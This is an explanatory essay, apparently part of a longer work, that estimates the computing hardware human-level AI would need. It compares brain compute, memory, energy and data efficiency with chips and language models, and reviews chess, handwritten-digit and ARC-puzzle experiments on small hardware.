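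The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 × 10¹² bytes a second. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ spikes cross synapses every second. If the machine had to fetch one byte for each spike, it would need six cards to read the data fast enough, although one card could do ten times the required arithmetic.

Byrnes avoids both problems by assuming that the machine stores what a person knows instead of a copy of every synapse. An RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes, his original limit, 100 times a second. He thinks this is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought, though he has no tight argument for it. His revised limit of 100 gigabytes does not fit on either consumer card, but a B200 could hold it and read it 80 times a second. Byrnes lists memory among the most likely ways he could be badly wrong. If the number of synapses does matter, he would expect a human-level system to need 10 to 100 terabytes.

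All of these figures are for running a finished system. A person who learns for 20 years with a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses:

20 years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

At its rated speed, one RTX 5090 would take about 200 years to do that much computation, while a thousand B200 chips would take a little over three days. These times assume a program that learns as efficiently as a child, and current methods may need far more computation. Carlsmith mentions ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it needs to classify one picture.

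Byrnes thinks the most likely danger is that researchers will build human-level AI without discovering some important principle that the brain uses. If they made up for it with more computing power, their system could need thousands of times more hardware than his gaming PC. The brain would still be proof that a smaller machine is possible, but that wouldn't help anyone who didn't know how to program one.

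## Is the brain an inefficient computer?

If the brain wastes most of its operations, a program could do the same work with far fewer. How efficient the brain is depends on the measure. It uses little energy and learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, but it takes a huge number of operations to do arithmetic. People who argue about the brain's efficiency often switch between these measures.

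### Twenty watts against a kilowatt

The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). In infants the share is closer to 50 percent. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and Jamadar (2025), in a review of its energy use, calls it remarkably efficient for its computational power.

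Nvidia's B200 chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load and can do 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate, the chip needs this much power to keep up:

1,000 watts ÷ 2.2 ≈ 450 watts

That is about 23 times what the brain uses. Jacob Cannell found a similar ratio of 30 in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), where he compared a 300-watt chip from 2021 with his figure of 10 watts for the brain. An earlier estimate by Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), was much higher. He put the power for simulating a brain at 200 kilowatts because he assumed that a chip does 5 billion FLOP per joule. He later marked that number as doubtful, and a B200 does about 2 trillion per joule.

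These comparisons count only arithmetic. A computer also has to move numbers from memory to the processor, and Cannell estimated the energy this takes for a network with as many connections as the brain. He assumed 10¹⁵ bits of stored connection strengths, 10⁻¹⁹ joules to move a bit one nanometre along a wire, and a memory chip 3 centimetres (3 × 10⁷ nanometres) from the processor. Reading everything 100 times a second then takes:

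10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁹ × 3 × 10⁷ × 100 = 300,000 watts

The brain avoids this because its synapses don't have to fetch their strengths. A data centre can use less energy per copy of the system by running 1,000 copies at once, so that each number it fetches serves all of them. Cannell thinks this would bring the power down to a kilowatt or less per copy. A compact store of knowledge would reduce the power even more. If Byrnes's original limit of 10 gigabytes is right, the same formula gives only 24 watts.

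Brains also spend more energy on moving signals than on combining them. Levy and Calvert (2021) drew up an energy budget for the cortex in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. An early version of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The split depends on what counts as computation, since a synapse both passes on a signal and changes its effect. Chips have the same imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers can take 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 64,000 times as much.

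### Is the brain close to the physical limits?

Levy and Calvert also calculated that a neuron gets about 10⁸ times fewer bits out of each joule than the best possible device would. Yudkowsky, quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), similarly estimates that the whole brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that the laws of physics allow. He points out that after each spike, every stretch of a nerve fibre has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) back through its membrane.

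Cannell thinks the brain is close to the limit for the kind of machine it is. He treats a synapse as a device that multiplies two numbers with 8-bit precision, so it must distinguish 2⁸ = 256 levels. The brain represents these levels by amounts of charge, and the random variation in a group of N charged particles is about √N. To tell 256 levels apart, a synapse needs roughly 256² ≈ 65,000 particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. From this he gets a minimum of about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications he thinks the brain does each second. He estimates that the wiring needs about the same amount of power again. By these estimates, the brain's 10 watts are only 5 to 50 times the minimum.

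The result depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits per synapse. Bartol and his colleagues found that a synapse has about 26 distinguishable strengths. About 700 particles would be enough for 26 levels, which would lower Cannell's minimum for the synapses about a hundredfold. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses dominate the energy use, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well.

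A writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil raised a more basic objection in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply with amounts of charge. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes a minimum of 0.32 electronvolts (an electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). The gap between the two minimums is enormous:

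| Operation | Energy in eV |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation on a B200 | 2,800,000 |
| One synaptic operation, if the brain does 10¹⁴ a second on 10 watts | 620,000 |
| One synaptic operation, if it does 10¹⁵ a second | 62,000 |
| Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication with charges | 6,000 |
| Thermodynamic minimum for an 8-bit digital multiplication | 0.32 |

The brain uses between 200,000 and 2 million times the thermodynamic minimum, so Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is about right. It uses only 10 to 100 times Cannell's minimum. To reach the thermodynamic minimum, a machine would have to recover most of the energy that keeps each bit safe from random noise, but ordinary computers turn all of it into heat. Cannell accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", and added that hardly anyone is working on machines that recover the energy.

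His estimate for the wiring has a more serious problem. Cannell pictured a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which copies a bit to the next and loses energy in doing so. This gave a minimum of about 10 femtojoules to move one bit one millimetre. In 2023 a reader organised a contest for technical arguments about his claims, with prizes that Cannell helped to fund. The winning comments appear in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, and one of them tests the minimum on a real product, a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. If 1 watt of signal goes in, 0.094 watts come out and 0.906 watts turn to heat, while the cable can carry about 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits a second. The loss is:

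0.906 ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 100,000 millimetres) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

This is well under a hundredth of Cannell's supposed minimum. Byrnes, who also won a prize, explained why the tile model fails. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises slowly enough, it rises along the whole wire at once, so no part is copying a bit from another. The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but now thought the tile model was probably invalid.

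The coaxial cable example refutes the proposed law of physics, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a better nerve fibre of the same size, because the cable is far thicker. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert expected signalling in nerve fibres to be very far from the theoretical limits of efficiency. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that nerve fibres may already be at or close to their physical limit, in which case evolution could not simply fit in more of them by making them thinner. Both can be true, because Wolpert was talking about physics in general and the magazine about living cells.

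This dispute matters less to the hardware argument than its length suggests, because energy per operation determines the electricity bill, not how many operations human-level thought requires. A home computer can draw 600 watts from a socket, whereas a human ancestor had to find food for every extra watt and get rid of the heat. One person who argued with Cannell pointed out that an AI rewriting its own code can find a way to do the same work in fewer steps, but can't change the thermodynamics of its chips.

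Cannell also argues separately that there are few steps to save. Evolution varied nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years and produced large brains of similar design in primates, elephants and whales. Programmers have also tended to reach the limits of each new games machine within a few years, and he thinks nobody will ever run a modern game engine on an Atari. He rightly calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about energy. Evolution could only build with cells, and the game programmers knew exactly what their programs had to do, whereas nobody can yet write down what a program for general intelligence has to do.

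### Ten seconds for one multiplication

Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 in their head might take ten seconds to arrive at 4,042. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations in that time, while a chip needs only one to do the multiplication. If that ratio held for all thinking, a computer could do a person's work at about a tenth of an operation per second, and even the 286 would be millions of times faster than necessary.

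The ratio doesn't hold, because very few of the 10¹⁶ operations contribute to the multiplication. The brain also has to process sight and sound and keep the body upright. It can't reassign its visual cortex to arithmetic for ten seconds, as a programmer can reassign a processor. Even the parts that do the multiplication work indirectly. They recall that seven times six is forty-two, hold a few digits in a memory that easily loses them, and keep track of which step comes next.

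The comparison is very different for vision. The image-recognition network in Carlsmith's estimate needs about 10⁹ operations per picture. A person doing them by mental arithmetic, at ten seconds each, would need more than 300 years, but the same person can recognise the picture after looking at it for a tenth of a second. The visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, performs about 10¹² to 10¹³ operations in that time. Carlsmith estimates that a network as good as a person would need 10¹¹. The brain therefore uses 10 to 100 times as many operations as the network, but the visual cortex is also judging distances and following movement at the same time. The brain is poorly suited to arithmetic, but there is no sign that it is inefficient by a factor of 10¹⁶ at the work it evolved to do.

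Cannell concedes the point about arithmetic. He measured the brain's efficiency on tasks that mattered in evolution, and he writes in a footnote to *Brain Efficiency* that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. He allows for exceptions like John von Neumann, who calculated unusually fast with an ordinary human brain.

Some scientific work resembles multiplication and some resembles vision, and the part that resembles vision determines how much hardware is needed. Suppose that a fraction a of a scientist's mental operations goes into work that a computer could do with almost no computation. The computer still has to do the remaining 1 − a. If a is 90 percent, it needs a tenth of the brain's operations. For it to need only a thousandth, a has to be 99.9 percent. Scientists have had computers for seventy years and have handed over their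 arithmetic, but we still need scientists. So with the programs known so far, much of science doesn't reduce to calculations that take little computation.

But chess players once thought the same about chess. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that small programs win at such games because the games are simple. Go follows from a few simple rules, so a network soon reaches a size beyond which it gains nothing, and most of a human brain is useless for the game. He argues that the real world is so complicated that larger networks keep getting better at predicting it. A commenter replied that machines also beat people at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over a map, which is much more complicated than Go. The commenter argued that if Cannell were right, the machines' advantage should shrink as the game becomes more complicated.

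Nobody knows where science falls on this scale. A mathematician works in a world with exact rules, as a Go player does, but has to choose which problems are worth solving. A biologist needs a lot of knowledge that doesn't follow from any short set of rules. Byrnes thinks that leaving out the brain's irrelevant work, such as the sense of smell, would save perhaps a factor of 2. He expects a larger but uncertain saving from a better design, because people have hardly evolved since they invented science and their brains are unlikely to be ideal for it.

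Yudkowsky points out that a chip can do a billion steps one after another in a second, while a neuron can do about a hundred. A fast machine can do the work of many slow ones by taking turns, but adding more slow machines doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. He concludes that a skilled builder who can use long chains of steps will need fewer operations in total to build general intelligence, and he considers this too obvious to qualify with "probably".

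An extra option can't raise the minimum, but it might not lower it by much. Cannell replies that a chip working on one step at a time leaves nearly all its circuits idle. It then does about 10⁹ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁵ when it does many simple ones at once. A step-by-step program is therefore faster only if it needs less than a millionth as many operations. Some calculations do offer large savings. Byrnes's example in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* is a loop of some 30 neurons that produces a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around the loop. A program can replace all of them with one line, y = sin(ωt + φ), where t is the time and ω and φ set the speed and starting point. Neither Byrnes nor Yudkowsky has shown how much of human thought consists of loops like that.

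### A hundred million words

Measured by how much experience it needs to learn, the brain is far more efficient than any language model. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by the age of 13. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 12 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child heard.

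*Brain Efficiency* gives a smaller gap, because Cannell credits an older person with 10 billion words. That assumes 5 words a second for 64 years, including sleep, so it is better understood as a count of moments than of words. More importantly, he argues that children don't learn from words alone. A child learns what "cup" means with a cup in view, while a language model has to learn it from other words. He estimates that each glance delivers about 100,000 bits after compression, so 10 billion glances deliver 10¹⁵ bits, compared with about 10¹² bits in GPT-3's training text.

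This probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it. Blind children learn to speak and can become scientists, although they receive none of those 10¹⁵ bits. Children also have better lessons, as Cannell points out. People talk to them about what they are looking at, while language models are trained on paragraphs drawn at random from the internet.

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Researchers compete to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that, on the contest's tests, the first year's winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words. A better network design helped. Many competitors tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly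 failed.

The tests cover grammar and the understanding of short texts, so a winning model is still far from the knowledge or conversation of a 13-year-old. The models also made up for the missing data with a lot of computation, by going through the same text many times. After the second contest, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that an entry's score was strongly related to its training compute. The best entry combined two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. In the category that added pictures, which should have made the models' experience more like a child's, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. For 2025 the organisers allowed at most ten passes through the text.

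In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how far unlimited computation can replace data. They used 200 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a person encounters in childhood. Enlarging the network and repeating the data helped at first, but then the model began to memorise the text instead of learning from it. They prevented this by penalising large parameters 30 times as strongly as usual and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that the combined method could match the standard one with about a fifth of the data. A single network an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

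That result fits Byrnes's suggestion that a learner needs much more capacity than it takes to store what it ends up knowing. But a fivefold saving is tiny beside a 100,000-fold gap. And if researchers can save data only by using more computation, better data efficiency won't reduce the hardware needed for training.

Cannell has argued that machines already match people in some other fields. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. He describes its Go training as 100,000 updates of about 4,000 positions each, which makes 400 million positions, or 4 million games. That is about a hundred times what a professional plays in ten years. But he writes that AlphaZero reached the level of human champions after about 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, which would roughly equal the professional's total. His comparison for photographs is better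 supported. A network can match a trained person with about 100 labelled examples per category, and he estimates that a person would need a 40-hour week to look through all of them once, though the network goes through them several times.

### A lifetime's computation

Operations and experience come together in training compute. Over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP. For a language model, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. For Llama 3.1 that gives:

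6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ parameters × 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta published the same total. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Developers of the largest models now rarely publish their own numbers.

| Learner | Training compute in FLOP | Compared with a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, a program for the game StarCraft, 2019 | 10²³ | 0.1 |
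| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| A person, 30 years | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4, 2023 (Cannell's estimate) | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 4, 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The difference in energy is larger still. A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1, on chips that draw up to 700 watts, which comes to at most about 22 million kilowatt-hours.

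If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, current models have thus used far more training compute than a person. At 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime would come to 10²⁶ FLOP, and only the last model in the table would exceed it. Cannell allows for 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP because chips handle the brain's scattered connections badly. He takes this total as a sign that human-level AI needs about as much compute as the largest models of 2023 used, and he doesn't expect anyone to find a method that needs drastically less.

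Ajeya Cotra used the lifetime figure in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world, as one of several ways to estimate the compute required. She estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP cost about 10 million dollars in 2019. She gave this approach only 5 percent of the weight, reasoning that if that much compute were enough, a rich company would probably have succeeded already. She also multiplied the figure by about 1,000, partly because existing models need more data than a person and partly because machines tend to use far more energy than their counterparts in nature.

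In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes answers that no company can run a method that nobody has discovered. He also thinks Cotra counts inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the amount a computer would need to imitate the brain, so it already includes the inefficiency of doing a neuron's work on a chip. Byrnes would multiply that figure by much less than 1, because he expects imitating neurons to be wasteful. His reply to Cotra about data depends on his assumption that the brain learns by a fundamentally different method from today's networks. If the brain learns in much the same way as they do, the amount of data they need is evidence about what a machine will need.

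The contrast also appears in the ratio between learning and working. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that raising a baby to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work, since the same brain does both. He cites a claim by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that for AI the factor might be several hundred million. Existing models have a lower ratio than that, but still a large one. A model needs about 2 operations per parameter to write a token, compared with 6 to learn from one, so the number of parameters cancels out. If Llama 3.1 writes ten tokens a second for a year, it produces 3.15 × 10⁸ of them, and the ratio is:

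(6 × 1.56 × 10¹³) ÷ (2 × 3.15 × 10⁸) ≈ 150,000

A model that could learn from 100 million words in a single pass would have a ratio of about 1. So people and language models differ in this ratio mostly because of the same difference in how much experience they have.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose explanation Byrnes passes on without endorsing it, thinks that people are unusual because they die too young to train a brain as large as theirs fully. Language models make the best use of their training compute when they read about 20 tokens for each parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses should learn from 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take about 13 million years at five tokens a second. Childhood couldn't evolve to last that long, so on his account people evolved brains much too large for the experience they get. If Shulman is right, a much smaller network could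 match a person after far more training, and modest hardware would be enough to run the system but not to train it.

Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is the main explanation. People often stop improving at a skill after some years, which is hard to explain if their brains are millions of years short of experience. He also sees no reason why a rule about current language models should apply to the cortex.

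### Did evolution do part of the training?

A newborn's brain already has its regions in place, and the baby looks at faces, cries when hungry and soon pays attention to speech. If evolution produced these features, the 10²⁴ operations of one lifetime leave out most of the computation that went into the brain. Cotra's report also estimates that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is more than any foreseeable computer could perform.

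The usual reply is that the genome has very little room to store the results of evolution. The human genome holds at most about 0.75 gigabytes, nearly 80,000 times less than the 59 terabytes that the synapses could hold. Most of the genome has no specific role in the brain, and much of the part that does is common to all mammals. People and chimpanzees differ in about 35 million single letters, or at most about 9 megabytes. Cannell describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, scaled up and trained for longer, and attributes most of people's advantage to language and culture.

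So a child can't inherit anything like a trained language model. Adults must have learned all their vocabulary, facts and skills within their lifetimes, from the experience and computation counted above. This is a strong reply to the claim that evolution did the same kind of training that AI companies do.

This argument is weaker against the claim that evolution found a very good way to learn. A few lines of code can let a learner succeed with far less experience. For instance, making an image-recognition network use the same edge detector across the whole picture adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A genome has room for thousands of such hints. Even a short description may take a very long search to find, as with the prime factors of a 600-digit number.

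Byrnes accepts that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuned details, such as which brain regions connect to which and how quickly each one learns, but he thinks a small team of programmers could get them right by trial and error. Others expect evolution's contribution to be much harder to reproduce, and compare it to something like learning from millions of lifetimes instead of one. The size of the genome can't settle this disagreement, because it limits how much evolution could pass on but not how many failed designs came first.

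## What have better methods achieved on old or small computers?

Nobody has written a human-level program, so researchers can't yet test how small a computer could run one. But they can test whether better programs reduce the hardware needed for simpler tasks. They take a task that once needed a large computer, apply the best methods now known, and find the smallest or oldest computer that can do it.

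### Chess on a PC from 1994

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, under tournament conditions. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed only for chess, and Coding Horror's *Chess* gives its speed as 200 million positions a second.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a study posted on LessWrong in August 2020, estimates how little hardware a modern chess program would have needed. The program, Stockfish 8, looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches with rules that people wrote. It played about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. A slower copy examined fewer positions per game, as it would on an older machine.

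The results gave each copy an Elo rating, the scale on which chess players are ranked. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the player's expected share of the points is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent is expected to score 64 percent of the available game points. The author then used speed tests of old PCs to determine which of them could examine enough positions within tournament time limits.

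Stockfish 8 needed about 68 million instructions per second to reach Kasparov's rating of roughly 2850. A 100-megahertz 486, a chip introduced in 1994, can do 70 million. So with the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 runs Stockfish 8 at about 6,200 positions a second, while Deep Blue examined about 32,000 times as many.

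That ratio overstates the improvement in software, because Deep Blue and Stockfish do different amounts of work to evaluate a position. The author compared Stockfish with the best PC programs of earlier years and concluded that better methods were equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

The author didn't run the program on a real 486. The experiment also gave every copy the same amount of memory, although old PCs had much less, and chess programs use memory to avoid analysing the same position twice. Deep Blue's victory also doesn't establish its rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that a program can win one match without being the stronger player overall, and dates the first program rated above the best human to 2006. This makes Deep Blue a less exact benchmark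 than it looks, but doesn't affect the estimate for the 486, which uses Kasparov's rating as its target.

The advantage of the newer program shrinks on slower machines, such as PCs with a 386 chip. Tests of another program, Houdini 3, show that extra speed matters more on a slow machine. Doubling the number of positions it could examine per move from 2,000 to 4,000 raised its rating by 303 points, while doubling from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. The LessWrong study suggests that future programs would gain less than a factor of 1,000 on a 486, because a very slow machine limits what any program can do. So we can't extend the result back to the computers of the 1970s, which McCarthy believed were fast enough for intelligence.

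Chess also suits this kind of improvement unusually well, because its rules are short and exact and a programmer who changes one line can play thousands of games to see whether it helped. Someone trying to improve a program that does science has no such test. Cannell's objection that small programs succeed at board games because the games are simple applies here too. Still, the chess study shows that a task can need far less hardware than it first required.

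### A neural network from 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 parameters and needed about 64,000 multiplications per digit. Training took three days on a workstation. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. He then tried to reduce its errors with methods developed in the 33 years since, without making the network slower to run.

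Karpathy believed that the original images had been lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same 16 by 16 pixels. He used the same numbers of images as LeCun, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Each row of this table keeps the changes in the rows above it:

| Change | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|
| None (methods of 1989) | 4.09% |
| A measure of error designed for choosing one of ten digits | 4.38% |
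| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted at random by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler artificial neurons | 1.59% |
| 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off random units in a network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Before adding more data, Karpathy had cut the errors by about 60 percent without needing more hardware to run the network. But the new methods required more passes through the images, and he estimated that training would have taken almost 12 days in 1989 instead of three.

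Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. Even with the old methods, more data reduced the error rate to 2.74 percent, though someone would have had to pay people to label the extra images. A tiny version of the transformer did worse than the 1989 design at the same size. Some of the most important later inventions only matter in much larger networks. He concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

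This result and the chess result measure different things, so the gap between them may be smaller than it looks. The chess study measured how much hardware a fixed level of skill required, while Karpathy measured how much skill improved when the hardware needed to run the network stayed the same. He didn't work out how large a network using 1989 methods would have to be to get only 1.59 percent of the digits wrong. If it would have to be a hundred times larger, the two results would agree.

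### Seven million parameters on ARC puzzles

A more recent test uses Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and people can solve them without special knowledge.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as lists of numbers. The network updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the previous notes, and then updates the draft once. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. On ARC-AGI-1, the first set of puzzles, it solved 44.6 percent with two attempts allowed. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion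 parameters, solved 15.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37 percent.

The small network uses far less memory than a language model, but not necessarily fewer operations. A grid can have 900 cells, and each pass takes about two operations per parameter for each cell. Jolicoeur-Martineau also has the network solve 1,000 altered versions of every puzzle, for example with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and takes the most common answer. That gives roughly:

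2 × 7 million × 900 cells × 21 passes × 16 rounds × 1,000 versions ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ operations

The Tiny Recursive Model uses as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 would need to write more than 50,000 tokens, given that DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. A gaming card running at its rated speed can do that many operations in less than a minute, but a 486 would take years. The Tiny Recursive Model is therefore good evidence that a solver needs little storage, but not that it can run on a slow computer.

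The network learned only from grid puzzles, including the worked examples (though not the answers) from the puzzles it would later have to solve. Training took about three days on four H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that can each do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At full speed that comes to 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of what a brain does in 30 years by Carlsmith's middle estimate, but the network can only do these puzzles. One RTX 5090 would need about four months for the same training.

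The network also has a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, which training adjusts along with the network's other numbers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy that solved 40 percent of the puzzles. When they gave the network the wrong list for each puzzle, it solved none, even though the worked examples had been part of its training. The network therefore needs more training before it can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle, while a person can start right away. Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the voting over 1,000 versions accounted for 10.75 percentage points of the score, and that the first of the network's repeated cycles produced most of the rest.

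Extra cycles help more with Sudoku. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced the separate draft and notes with a single set of numbers, some of which change quickly and some slowly. They trained a 5-million-parameter version on 1,000 hard Sudokus, with many reshuffled copies of each. It solved 85 percent of new puzzles after 8 cycles, 91 percent after 16 and nearly 97 percent after 64. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments, a network with four layers did worse than one with two, probably because the larger network could more easily memorise so few examples.

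CompressARC, an even smaller system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, needed no large computer at any stage. It has 76,000 parameters, which start as random numbers for each puzzle. It looks for the shortest description that accounts for the grids, the same principle behind Chollet's search for short programs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070 gaming card. However, Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge about grids into the network's design.

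### Large models catch up

The small networks didn't keep their lead. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the first set but harder rules:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 2025 | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' version, 2026 | 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| NVARC, 2025 | 4 billion | Not given | 24.0% |
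| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Not published | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The systems weren't all tested on the same set of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little. The difference between 8 percent and over 90 percent is too large to be explained by the choice of puzzles. The last row comes from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, where Alberto adds that the model's cost per puzzle was negligible.

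NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, won the 2025 contest on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a language model they had trained further on similar puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at 81 cents per puzzle, and a program that made it check and revise its answers raised that to 54 percent at $31 per puzzle. Contest entries can use only about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The contest therefore rewards economical methods in a way that commercial competition doesn't.

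The results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for OpenAI's newest model with two of them. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they fit into its working memory. OpenAI designed both of those features. ARC Prize ran the test with different amounts of reasoning:

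| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many outlets, including TNW, that had compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with a score of 99.9 percent for Astra. With OpenAI's own settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

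A better method can save a lot of computation even on the largest systems. Both columns show the same network, but better handling of its memory improved its scores more than any increase in reasoning did, and for less money. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels. A large model can therefore learn a new game from little data, at least after training on an enormous amount of other data. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

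Small teams working on ARC-AGI-3 have also turned to general models. In mid-2026 ARC Prize gave prizes to the three best entries so far in that year's contest, and all three used open models with 27 or 31 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 27 gigabytes, so it just fits on an RTX 5090. The winning team reported that most of its improvement came from better base models and letting the model look at pictures of the game. The team's hand-designed tools made the results worse.

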